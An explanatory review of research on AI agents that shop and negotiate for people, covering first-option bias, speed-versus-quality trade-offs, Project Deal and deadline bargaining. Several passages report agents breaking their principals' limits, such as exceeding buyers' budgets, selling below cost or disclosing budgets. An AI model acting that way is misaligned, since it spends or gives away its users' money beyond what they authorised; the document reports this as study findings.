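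A small price difference often cancels a model's preference for the first option. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked seven models to choose between two pairs of headphones or two coffee machines, and raised the price of one product in steps to see when the model stopped choosing it. When the products were identical and cost the same, every model nearly always chose the one listed first. But for the models that respond strongly to price, being listed first was worth at most 3.2% of the price, or about $2 on a $65 product. It was worth 14% to GPT-4o mini, and more than 80% to Amazon's Nova Micro and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which largely ignored price.

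Both this study and Microsoft's tested GPT-4o. The model took the first proposal every time in Microsoft's table, but when Buecheler and colleagues made one of two identical products 10% more expensive, it chose that product only 1% of the time. If GPT-4o had read all three proposals in Microsoft's market, it would probably have chosen a later one that was a few percent cheaper. When one product also carried a marketing claim, such as "best-seller", GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of trials overall, and in about 65% when the claim had little influence.

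In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models 3,600 hotel choices based on 179 real New York properties, and ran each choice in both orders. Five small or weak models booked whichever hotel came first between 88% and 100% of the time. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, and a separate study also found that its choices depend mostly on position. The other 23 models responded to the hotels themselves, and GPT-5.4 responded most strongly to price, but one of the 23 still chose the first hotel 80.7% of the time. Kireyev uses first-proposal bias to screen models, reasoning that a model's preferences can't be measured if it ignores the options.

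Order also affects people, but only slightly. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 30 people choose between pairs of products from an online shop, and order shifted their choices by 4 percentage points. The 17 models tested were generally much more sensitive than people to how the options were presented.

### How to separate the causes

None of these studies sends the offers one at a time, so they don't show whether a model that can compare offers would wait for the rest to arrive. The logs from Microsoft's original runs might partly resolve this if they record whether the agent had already fetched the other two proposals when it paid.

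A new experiment could control when the agent sees each offer and make one of the later offers cheaper. In the first condition, all three offers would arrive together, in shuffled order. If the agent still picks the offer at the top of the prompt, reading order is the cause. If it picks the cheapest, it can compare offers, and the problem is that it normally stops too early.

The experimenters could then send the offers a few seconds apart and tell half of the agents that two more are on the way. An agent that paid early only because it expected no more offers should now fetch its messages again. An agent that accepts any good enough offer should still pay, unless the first offer is well above the average price it knows. Increasing the discount on the late offer in steps, as Buecheler and colleagues did with their products, would show how much money being first is worth. The test would also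 need larger samples, because reliably telling a 60% share from an 80% share takes about 80 purchases in each condition, roughly five times as many as Microsoft's test seems to have had.

The answer would affect which remedy works. An offer window is a fixed period for collecting offers before the agent may accept one. It would stop an agent from paying too soon, but it would not help one that compares offers badly.

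A study of selling agents suggests that buying agents can simply take the first offer that arrives. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one seller negotiated with several buyers in private conversations, with too few messages to bargain fully with all of them. Every buyer made an opening offer before the seller's first turn, so no buyer could gain by getting in early. General-purpose models still tended to fixate on the highest bid so far, even though another buyer might have had a larger budget. Liu and colleagues then trained a seller by reinforcement learning, rewarding it based on the surplus it earned. It learned to test what different buyers would pay before settling on one, and earned substantially more than the frontier models.

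## When does a quick answer beat a better one?

A quick answer beats a better one when the deal may disappear or change before the better answer is ready. In a fighting game and a simulated stock market, language models did best at an intermediate speed. Above that speed, the harm from extra mistakes outweighed the benefit of answering sooner. Slow replies seem to do less harm in negotiation. In a November 2026 tournament, the most profitable language model took about 30 seconds per reply, and slowness ruined the results of only one model, which kept missing a 90-second limit.

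### Why better answers take longer

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token requires a pass through the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. A larger model has more weights, so each token takes longer. Reasoning also slows the answer because it adds tokens.

Developers can speed up a model by storing its numbers less precisely. The FP16 format uses 16 bits per number, FP8 uses 8, and FP4 uses 4, which allows only sixteen values. The software scales each number, rounds it to the nearest value the format can hold, and reverses the scaling after the calculation. Shorter numbers take less time to move and multiply, but the rounding introduces errors. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that FP8 can run up to twice as fast as FP16 with almost no loss of quality. FP4 can be up to four times as fast, but it often severely damages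 the model's answers. A model with 14 billion parameters took 1,302 milliseconds per decision at FP16, 801 at FP8 and 489 at FP4, but its FP4 answers were useless.

### How long should an agent think?

For a task that waits for the agent, such as summarising a document, the reward depends only on the quality of the answer. When the world keeps moving, Kang and colleagues write the total reward as

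r = Σ R(a | E(t + Δ))

Here a is the action, t is when the agent started thinking, Δ is how long it took, and E(t + Δ) is the state of the world when the action takes effect. If nothing changes during Δ, the delay does no harm. This is often true in a two-party negotiation, where an offer usually stands until someone answers it.

The cost of thinking is easy to work out if a deal has the same chance of disappearing in every second and lasts T seconds on average. Suppose a quick answer takes t1 seconds and leads to a deal worth V1 to the principal, while a careful answer takes t2 seconds and leads to a deal worth V2. The careful answer is better if

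V2/V1 > exp((t2 − t1)/T)

Suppose the careful answer takes 30 seconds longer. If deals stay available for a minute on average, the careful answer has to lead to a deal worth 65% more to make up for the deals lost by waiting. If they stay available for ten minutes, 5% more is enough, and if they stay available for an hour, less than 1%. An agent haggling over an old folding bike should therefore usually take its time, while an agent racing a rival to trade on an outdated price should act quickly, because that price may last less than a second.

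### A trading simulator and a fighting game

Kang and colleagues tested this trade-off on Alibaba Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Their trading simulator, HFTBench, replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from August 5, 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000 and sees the same data. When the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%, the agent decides whether to trade, and a one-minute pause follows each decision.

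They also developed a method, FPX, that runs some of a model's layers at FP4 and the rest at FP8. It first passes sample text through each layer at FP16 and at FP4 and measures how much the output changes. It then converts the layers that change least. Each converted layer saves about the same amount of time, so the only question is which ones do the least harm. These are the six best results on HFTBench:

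| Model size | Average bits per number | Latency | Daily yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, mixed | 7.2 | 713 ms | 26.52% |
| 14B | 8 | 801 ms | 23.14% |
| 14B | 16 | 1,302 ms | 17.20% |
| 7B | 16 | 619 ms | −3.28% |
| 7B, mixed | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.25% |
| 7B | 8 | 394 ms | −12.94% |

Every version of the 14B model made money, and making it faster increased its profit. The 7B model was always faster than the 14B, but every version of it lost money, and speeding it up increased its losses. Kang and colleagues explain that speed does not help an agent that makes poor decisions, and can make it lose money sooner.

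HFTBench's simulated exchange ranks agents by response time and gives faster ones better prices. The results therefore show how much quality an agent should give up for speed under that rule, but not whether real markets have such a rule. Kang and colleagues note that other traders close such price gaps within milliseconds, so an agent that needs 713 milliseconds would be too late.

The exact yields deserve little weight because they come from two stocks on one day, and for FPX the paper reports only each model's best setting. The two fastest 7B versions differ by 8 milliseconds in latency but by almost 6 percentage points in yield, which looks more like noise than an effect of speed.

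The second test was the video game *Street Fighter*, where small models did better. A 3B model with 30% of its layers at FP4 came first, with a latency of 195 milliseconds. The fastest model, a 1.5B version at 142 milliseconds, finished behind several slower ones. It played worse, and its extra speed didn't help because the game accepts only about five actions a second.

The table shows what happened as FPX converted more layers to FP4. The win rates are for the 3B model against its own FP16 version.

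| Layers at FP4 | 14B latency | 14B daily yield | 3B latency | 3B win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 801 ms | 23.14% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.52% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.93% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

The top row for the 3B model nearly isolates the effect of speed. Both players had the same weights, and FP8 barely reduces quality, but one answered in 222 milliseconds and the other in 349. If each figure is based on 40 matches, as the paper's set-up suggests, the faster version won 29. Equal players would produce a result that lopsided less than 1% of the time. The gain from FPX itself is less certain, because its best setting won 80%, only three matches more.

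Other real-time games also penalise slow models. *ROAR* (2026) compares models playing a shooting game in turns and in real time. All of them scored lower on average in real time, partly because a target may have moved by the time a model fires. Delay also affected which agents had the advantage. A price offer normally stays the same while an agent considers it, so a slow response is much less likely to be out of date.

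### Negotiating against a time limit

*Choose Your Agent* used Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Gemini 2.5 Pro because of a time limit. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with 60 seconds for each proposal. Flash's ten-second replies took up about 18% of that time. Pro did slightly better in simulations, but its replies took over 40 seconds and would have used up at least two thirds of the limit.

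The slower model was impractical mainly because people needed time to read its advice and decide what to do. The experiment also had a mode in which the AI acted without asking. In that mode, a 40-second answer would still have arrived in time, but it would have left no time to retry if the first attempt failed.

*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on slow negotiators, using a simulated freight market. The researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation software. In their market, every shipper bargains over price with every carrier at the same time, and each side gets six turns. A matching procedure then pairs shippers with carriers, favouring the cheapest carriers and the best-paying shippers, so an agent can agree a price and still lose the job to a rival. Answering early helps only when there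 is a tie, which the procedure breaks in favour of the deal that took fewer turns.

The main tournament had nine negotiating programs, none of them language models. Two followed fixed rules, one searched over guesses about the other side's limit, and two calculated the offer with the highest expected value. Two more imitated one of the expected-value programs, and the last two were trained with reinforcement learning. They played 400 negotiations in a balanced market and 432 in each of two markets where carriers or shippers were scarce.

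Among carriers in the balanced market, an imitator called ML2 earned the most, $98.50 per negotiation, but it was statistically tied with three others. Both rule-based programs lost money. No program led in every condition. One of the reinforcement learners had trained without rivals, and the share of its negotiations that ended in a match fell from 62% to 16% when carriers had to compete for scarce shippers.

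De Avila-Armenta and colleagues then tested nine open-weight language models, each in 40 negotiations as a shipper and 40 as a carrier. Each model competed with three of the programs: ML2, a calculating program called OPT2, and R, the weakest of the rule-based ones. A reply had to arrive within 90 seconds. After three failed attempts, the model forfeited. These are the shipper results:

| Model | Average reply time | Matched | Average profit |
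|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2.3 s | 50% | $2.70 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.3 s | 97% | $462.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 21.7 s | 95% | $379.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 s | 100% | $548.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.4 s | 60% | $406.90 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 10.6 s | 100% | $584.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30.2 s | 97% | $1,264.10 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 31.0 s | 100% | $908.80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 92.0 s | 3% | $3.80 |

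Llama 3.3 70B took twelve times as long per reply as Llama 3.1 8B and earned 2.3 times as much. Over six replies, the larger model would need almost three minutes more. By the formula above, it would still be the better choice unless deals lasted less than about three minutes on average.

DeepSeek-R1 70B got a match in only 2.5% of its negotiations because its calls averaged about 92 seconds, just over the timeout. In one case that the researchers reconstructed, it made nine attempts at its first decision over three successive days. Eight timed out and the ninth hit a server error. The researchers blame their hardware, a single graphics card with too little memory for models of this size. A better machine or a longer timeout could have changed the result.

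Forfeiting can even look like success. A carrier without a match scored zero, while the rule-based R lost an average of $60.90. DeepSeek-R1 70B made almost no deals and lost an average of 40 cents, so it beat R by a statistically significant margin.

The language models lost significantly to ML2 and OPT2 in 32 of 36 comparisons and won none. ML2 and OPT2 are probably also much faster, because they run short calculations instead of generating text. The trade-off between speed and quality is clearest within one family of models. For haggling over a single price, a small specialised program may be both faster and better at negotiating than a language model. That may not hold for newer models, since the tournament included none of the leading ones and gave each model the same fixed prompt.

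### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have slowed down one of two otherwise identical negotiating agents and measured the effect on the deal. Project Deal instead varied the model and gave no reward for speed. Benchmarks usually ignore elapsed time. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) scores 13 models on six measures, including how much surplus they win and how well they infer the other side's limit, but response time is not one of them. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* counts delay in rounds. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* uses a real clock but delays both agents by the same rule.

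Comparing fast models with slow ones doesn't isolate speed, because the models also differ in skill. In *Four Bridges* (2026), agents talk and choose between rooms, some with food and one deadly, and only some agents know in advance which is which. GPT-5.6 Terra was the fastest model, with a median latency of 2.4 seconds and typically 13 turns per game. Grok 4.6 was the slowest, at 8.7 seconds and 4 turns. In games where they didn't know which room was which, Terra entered the deadly room 33% of the time and Grok 39%, but the second-fastest model did so only 25% of the time. Speed might have helped, but differences in skill could easily hide its effect.

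The closest existing test used simple bidding programs. Blazek, Olson and Harris (2025), in *The Effects of Latency on a Progressive Second-Price Auction*, simulated 100 buyers competing for shares of a divisible resource such as network bandwidth. The buyers were split into 50 pairs. The two buyers in each pair had identical valuations, but on average one reconsidered its bid about every 1.2 seconds and the other about every 21 seconds. The slower buyer's bids also took 17 times as long to arrive.

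Both twins ended up equally well off. While the bids were still changing, the fast twin had a gain more of the time, so its speed would have helped if buyers were using the bandwidth during the auction. The slow twin could catch up because the auction continued until no buyer had much to gain from a new bid. An agent that loses a sale to a faster rival can't catch up this way.

The missing experiment would be simple to run. Two copies of one model, given the same instructions except for their roles, would bargain over an item. Software would hold back one copy's finished messages for a fixed time, so the delay could not affect how well the model wrote them. The delayed copy would be the buyer in half of the negotiations and the seller in the other half.

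If waiting doesn't hurt either side, theory predicts no reliable advantage for the faster copy. If it still did better, the models might be reacting to slowness itself, which the experimenters could check by hiding when messages were sent. They could then add a random risk that talks break down, at an average rate of once a minute. With response times of 2 and 8 seconds, Rubinstein's model predicts that the faster copy gets about 80% of the surplus. The experimenters could also add a second seller, delay one seller's offers, and lower the delayed seller's price until the buyer's agent preferred it, which would measure the value of speed when sellers compete.

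*GPTNT* (2026) has two models cooperate to defuse a simulated bomb, either with the clock running while they generate text or with the game paused. A negotiation experiment could use the same control, and any advantage that disappeared when the clock stopped would be due to speed. If each copy's share of the surplus typically varies by about 20 percentage points between negotiations, 125 negotiations per condition would usually be enough to detect an average departure of 5 points from an even split.

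### What faster service costs

In late 2026, running a leading model up to 2.5 times as fast usually costs twice as much. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists standard prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and fast-mode prices of $16 and $80. Anthropic says fast mode uses the same model at the same quality, and offers it only on its larger models. OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* lists the same fast-mode prices for GPT-6.2 Astra, and $4 and $20 for GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI states the 2.5-fold speed-up only for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and guarantees no minimum speed for the GPT-6 models.

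Fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 used to cost up to six times the standard rate for the same 2.5-fold gain in speed, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. Google sells a similar service, which Google's *Priority inference* describes as having lower latency and the highest reliability. The news site Parameter reported in April that Google's service cost 75% to 100% more than standard service.

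Paying for faster responses does not guarantee them at the busiest times. Google serves requests above a customer's priority limit at the standard level, according to *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API*. Anthropic's coding tool also returns to standard speed at its fast-mode limit, and OpenAI may do the same when a customer's traffic rises too quickly. An agent that sends a burst of requests when a popular item goes on sale could therefore lose the extra speed when it needs it.

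Suppose a buyer's agent on Fable 5.2 reads 5,000 tokens and writes 2,100 for a reply, most of them reasoning. Ignoring discounts for repeated text, the reply costs 12.4 cents at standard speed and 24.8 cents in fast mode. Writing it takes about 34 seconds at the 62 tokens a second that Artificial Analysis measured for Fable 5.1, or about 14 seconds in fast mode, so the buyer pays an extra 12.4 cents to save about 20 seconds.

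If the buyer is about to agree to $65 for the folding bike, $15 below their limit, fast mode is worth paying for if someone else would otherwise take the bike within about 40 minutes on average. On a contract with $15,000 to gain, the break-even time is almost a month. The price of fast mode hardly matters for valuable deals, but a faster reply helps only if it can change the outcome. If the other side will wait and has no rival offer, the buyer gains nothing by replying faster.

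Less reasoning is a cheaper way to save time. Cutting the reply from 2,100 tokens to 840 also brings it down to about 14 seconds, and it then costs only 7.4 cents. Fast mode costs 17.4 cents more, about 1% of the buyer's $15 gain, so it is worth using only if the extra reasoning improves the deal by more than that. Neither method may give a lasting advantage over rival buyers. If every buyer's agent becomes 20 seconds faster, their replies arrive in the same order as before, and each buyer has paid more or settled for a less careful answer.

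## Does the newer or larger model get the better deal?

The newer or larger model usually gets the better deal when both agents run on models from the same developer. When the developers differ, a model's general ability predicts the winner less well, and in 2026 small models trained to sell beat much larger general-purpose ones. The best evidence from sales of real people's belongings comes from Project Deal, Anthropic's staff market. The stronger model was worth a few dollars per item there, and people with the weaker one showed little sign of noticing.

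### Project Deal

Anthropic gave each of the 69 participants $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell or buy and how their agents should behave, and their answers shaped the agents' instructions. The agents then negotiated in Slack over more than 500 items, including a snowboard and a bag of ping-pong balls.

The four runs took place at the same time. Two used only Opus 4.5 agents, and two randomly mixed Opus with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Participants didn't know about the difference, and they learned which run was real only after a survey. The real run used only Opus agents, so nobody handed over goods on terms that Haiku had negotiated.

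The software called on agents in random order, so the gap in results reflects capability rather than speed. Capability here includes spotting a good trade as well as haggling over it.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Price received as seller | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
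| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two models were equally good. The median item sold for $12, so each price effect is about a fifth of a typical price. Together, the two effects mean the same item would sell for about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. The folding bike's $27 gap is ten times the average seller effect, so it is not a typical example.

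Two extra deals is a large effect, since people averaged fewer than six per run, counting both purchases and sales. But more deals are not always better. In the real run, an Opus agent bought someone a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

The price estimates compare sales of the same item across runs, but Anthropic did not randomly assign trading partners. If Opus agents were better at finding promising partners, the estimates may overstate how well they haggle. Raw averages are even less reliable because they mix different items. Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, a gap more than twice the estimated buyer effect.

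### Did anyone notice?

Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage, based partly on almost identical fairness ratings for the two models. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results.

The ranking is weak evidence either way. At least 20 of the 28 people would have had to prefer Opus for a standard test to find a statistically significant preference, and 17 did. If 61% of all users would really prefer their Opus results, as that count suggests, an experiment this small would detect it only about one time in six. Preferring the Haiku run also wasn't necessarily a mistake, because the two runs produced different trades. Someone who got the chair they wanted might not mind paying $2.45 more for it.

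The fairness ratings may also be flawed. The scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other, and if those parties were the buyer and the seller, a Haiku user's bad purchases and bad sales would cancel out in the average. However, participants saw their results from all four runs before answering. In an ordinary market, the bike's owner would see only the $38 price and be even less likely to notice the worse deal.

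The participants were volunteers from the company that makes Claude and may have been more forgiving of it than the public. Only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. Random assignment makes the price gap more trustworthy than the survey, but only for this kind of market, where colleagues traded cheap goods with money they had been given. A company would have more reason to have its agent exploit a weak opponent.

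A loss that nobody notices may still be unfair, even though both sides gain from every deal as long as the agents respect their principals' limits. People often pay more than a neighbour for the same thing without calling it an injustice. Someone might also choose a worse agent because it is cheaper, but this is a fair trade only if they know what they are giving up. In Project Deal, the people given Haiku didn't know, and the random draw that assigned it had nothing to do with the bike. Outside an experiment, people would probably get the model they could afford, so the losses would fall mostly on those with less money. The gap could also last, because a seller who believes that $38 is the going rate has no reason to switch agents or complain.

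### Cars, electronics and houses

A simulation with more expensive goods found larger losses, mainly for sellers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, made nine models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba bargain over cars, electronics and houses. They collected real list prices for 100 products and had GPT-4o estimate each one's cost to the seller. Both agents knew the list price, but only the seller's agent knew the cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below cost to 20% above the list price.

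Zhu and colleagues measured how much money users lose with a weak agent by comparing 39 negotiations that ended in a deal under every pairing in the table, with DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model. The last column applies the average discount to one car in their dataset, a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount | Change in average payment | Seller's profit on the Camry |
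|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | – | $3,750 |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | +2.09% | $4,592 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | +2.09% | $4,551 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | +1.10% | $4,028 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | −14.13% | $715 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | −7.62% | $1,865 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | −6.94% | $2,357 |

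The 14.13% is the drop in the price paid, though Zhu and colleagues describe it as lost profit. The seller's cost stays the same, so profit falls by a much larger percentage, about four fifths on the Camry. The payment figures also depend heavily on expensive houses, since the average payment was about $1.4 million.

Weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more, probably because the discount they could lose was small. Two strong agents settled just 6% below the list price, and a GPT-3.5 buyer got half that discount. A buyer could push a weak seller down to cost or below.

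Weak models also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8% of negotiations and sold below cost in 7.9%, compared with 1.7% and 0.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that agreed to pay $900 for an iPhone when the buyer wanted to spend $500. Agents with generous budgets tended to accept the first price that fitted the budget, and average discounts differed by almost 9 percentage points between the two ends of the budget range. Some agents told the seller their budget and then paid more than the list price.

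### What newer models show

GPT-3.5 was already old when Zhu and colleagues tested it, so a large gap was to be expected. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* tested newer models and found a similar advantage for the stronger model when both came from the same developer. Swapping the two models between sides moved the split by about 17 percentage points. A strong model could still do badly against other developers' models. In the same paper, Alibaba's flagship Qwen model kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to other developers' flagships, while Google's kept 48%.

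Size is an even less reliable guide. Zhu and colleagues found that larger Qwen2.5 models got better deals than smaller ones, but Oh and colleagues found no consistently strong link between size and bargaining performance across developers. On December 5, Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) reported a new comparison of five leading models but did not name the winner.

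Training a model to negotiate can matter more than making it larger. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four of Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers, rewarding them for the value of the contracts they closed. They tested every seller in the same 1,152 negotiations against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra as buyers. A score of 1 means the seller always got its best possible contract, and a negotiation without a deal scores −0.3.

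| Seller | Average score |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, trained | 0.601 |
| Gemma 4 12B, untrained | 0.525 |
| Gemma 4 4.5B, trained | 0.518 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.515 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.504 |

The trained 4.5B model matched the two frontier models and fits on a single graphics card with 48 GB of memory. Since small models usually answer faster, training could weaken the trade-off between speed and quality. But the gains may not carry over to every market. In used-car sales, which Tabacof and Joglekar left out of training, only two of eight trained versions clearly beat their untrained originals.

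In *Learning to Sell* (2026), a 30B model trained as a seller earned more than GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, partly by refusing poor offers. It sold 64.7% of its items, while GPT-5.4 sold 78.1%. An owner who cares more about selling an item than about its price might prefer GPT-5.4.

The user's instructions matter too, although the evidence conflicts. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no detectable effect once Anthropic accounted for higher asking prices. In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra had people write instructions for agents haggling over a used Toyota. Results varied systematically with who wrote the instructions, and using better models made "not much of a difference". These participants could test their instructions in simulations and earned more if their agents did well, so they probably put more effort into their instructions than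 Anthropic's staff, who gave theirs in a short interview.

### Will the gap close as weak models improve?

Some of the losses come from mistakes, such as selling the bike for $25 when the owner wanted at least $30. Better models make fewer of them. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, the middle tier in 0.6%, and the flagships in none. Extra software can also help. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave models a module that tracks what the other side seems to want and another that plans each round. The weaker models improved most, and Baidu's ERNIE-4.5 rose from twelfth to seventh of 13 in negotiations over several issues.

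Selling for $38 to a buyer who would have paid $80 is a different kind of loss, because it depends on how the two agents compare. If both improve equally, the price may not change. The gap remains even when agents avoid loss-making deals. The flagship models made none, but the split between them moved by 7 to 18 percentage points depending on which developer's model was selling.

There may be a limit to how much an agent can gain from skill. Skill makes no difference in Rubinstein's model, because both sides already know each other's limits and play perfectly. Real agents have to guess the other side's limit, so better guessing could keep getting them better deals for a long time. A buyer's good alternative elsewhere also limits what a seller can charge, whether the seller's advantage is skill or speed.

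The lasting gap may be between agents trained for a particular market and general assistants. Liu and colleagues trained a 30B seller agent and raised its share of the surplus from 18.6% to 77%. A retailer that negotiates thousands of times a day has the data and the incentive to do this, while someone selling one bike does not.

### Are people better off haggling for themselves?

Someone with a weak agent may still do better than they would by haggling themselves. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) argues that having agents compete in place of people creates a new source of inequality, but people already differ greatly in how well they bargain. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* leaves open whether inequality between agents is more troubling than existing kinds.

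Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-5 against business school students finishing a negotiation course. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, with GPT-5 always buying, the students got 39.7% of the surplus. Two copies of GPT-5 would each average 50% if they took turns buying and selling, so a student might gain about ten percentage points by delegating to GPT-5. People without training might gain more. In a job negotiation with several issues to trade off, coached students got 53.8%, which was not significantly different from an even split. GPT-5 was a leading model of its time, and a cheap agent might not beat the students.

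*Choose Your Agent* shows that one person's agent can help others too. In its chip-trading game, each player valued the colours differently, so a trade could make both sides richer. When players could hand their turns to an AI delegate, groups earned about 16% more than unaided groups had in an earlier experiment. Counterparts who had no help earned 21.6% more. The evidence for the group gain is suggestive (p = 0.033, or 0.10 after correcting for multiple comparisons). An AI adviser whose suggestions people could change produced no detectable gain, yet 44% of participants preferred it and only 19% preferred the delegate. Haggling over the price of one bike offers less room for shared gains.

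AI agents don't always trade better than people. Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated classic market experiments with language models in place of people. Prices took longer than in human markets to reach the level that balances supply and demand, or never reached it, so the models captured less of the possible gains from trade. When the models chose to trade instead of continuing to adjust their prices, their reasoning tended to shift from strategy towards urgency.

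Delegating may also change who loses. Imas and colleagues compared their agents with people haggling over the same car and found that results were at least as unequal with agents. The effects of gender and personality sometimes reversed, so some weak hagglers may do well through an agent and some strong ones may do badly. None of these studies tested this directly by having the same people face a retailer's agent twice, once on their own and once through a cheap agent.

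## How do negotiating agents cope with a clock and a deadline?

Agents built on language models negotiate poorly under a deadline when they aren't told how much time remains. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, two copies of GPT-5.1 closed 12 of 300 deals when told the time limit only at the start, and 97 of 300 when told the remaining time at every turn. Older negotiating programs avoid this problem by lowering their demands on a schedule. A deadline can also make speed more valuable, because an agent gains if it can make an offer too late for the other side to reply. Unpredictable delays remove much of that gain.

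### Why people settle at the last moment

People often reach agreement just before a deadline. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70% settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13% on the day of the trial. Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker found the same pattern in laboratory bargaining in 1988. When the terms of the bargaining changed, this pattern changed far less than other features of the outcome.

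One explanation is that people wait on purpose, because an offer made at the last second is an ultimatum. Gneezy and colleagues tested this with a game in which a proposer and a responder divide 25 tokens. The proposer can make as many offers as they like, each higher than the last, and both players get nothing if they never agree. Without a deadline, a responder who cares only about money should keep refusing until an offer leaves the proposer with one token. With a deadline, the proposer should wait until the responder has no time to hold out for more, and then offer a single token.

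| Condition | Average accepted offer | Games without a deal |
|---|---|---|
| One responder, no deadline | 13.3 tokens | 12.7% |
| One responder, three minutes | 11.5 tokens | 20.2% |
| One responder, one minute | 10.5 tokens | 22.0% |
| Two responders, no deadline | 10.6 tokens | 0.7% |
| Two responders, three minutes | 8.5 tokens | 0.4% |

The deadline helped proposers, but far less than the theory predicted. The timing of agreements fitted the theory better. With one responder and a one-minute limit, 87.5% of agreements came in the last ten seconds. Without a limit, 42% came in the first forty seconds.

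If failed games count as zero, the one-minute deadline raised the proposer's average earnings from 10.2 to 11.3 tokens a game and cut the responder's from 11.7 to 8.2, so proposers gained much less than responders lost. Adding a second responder helped the proposer more than a three-minute deadline did, and almost every game with a second responder ended in a deal. A buyer's agent may therefore gain more from having another seller to turn to than from timing its offers well.

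In other experiments, too, people reached fewer deals under tight deadlines. *Bargaining under time pressure from deadlines* found that first proposals, concessions and settlements hardly changed as time grew shorter, but more negotiations failed and fewer pairs agreed on an equal split. Failures increased most among pairs whose first proposals conflicted.

### The last offer and the late message

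Suppose the talks over the folding bike end at noon, and an offer counts only if it arrives by then. Just before noon, the seller's agent asks for $79. The buyer's agent has no time to counter, so it can accept a gain of $1 or get nothing. If it cares only about money, it accepts, and the seller gets $49 of the $50 surplus.

This plan works only if the seller's agent can predict how long its message will take. Suppose each message is equally likely to take any time from zero to four seconds, and accepting an offer takes no time. The seller's agent then has to send its offer four seconds before noon to be sure it arrives in time. On average, the offer arrives with two seconds left, which gives a counteroffer a 50% chance of getting through. A counteroffer of $31 would gain the buyer $49, so the chance to make one is worth about $24.50. The buyer's agent should therefore refuse anything above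 about $55.50, which is close to an even split.

If the seller's messages take at most one second, while the buyer's still take up to four, the seller's agent can wait until one second before noon to make its offer. The offer typically arrives with half a second left, and a counteroffer arrives in time only one time in eight. That chance is worth about $6 to the buyer, so the buyer's agent should accept a price of up to about $74. In this bike sale, a lead of a few seconds is worth about $18, even though neither side would otherwise mind waiting.

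These figures leave out the earlier part of the talks. Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, analysed a model of the whole negotiation in which each offer takes a random time to arrive. In equilibrium, both sides stall early on, make and reject offers later, and agree late if at all. They sometimes miss the deadline even though both would gain from a deal. The expected split is close to even, but this result does not carry over to a fast agent facing a slow one because the equilibrium is symmetric.

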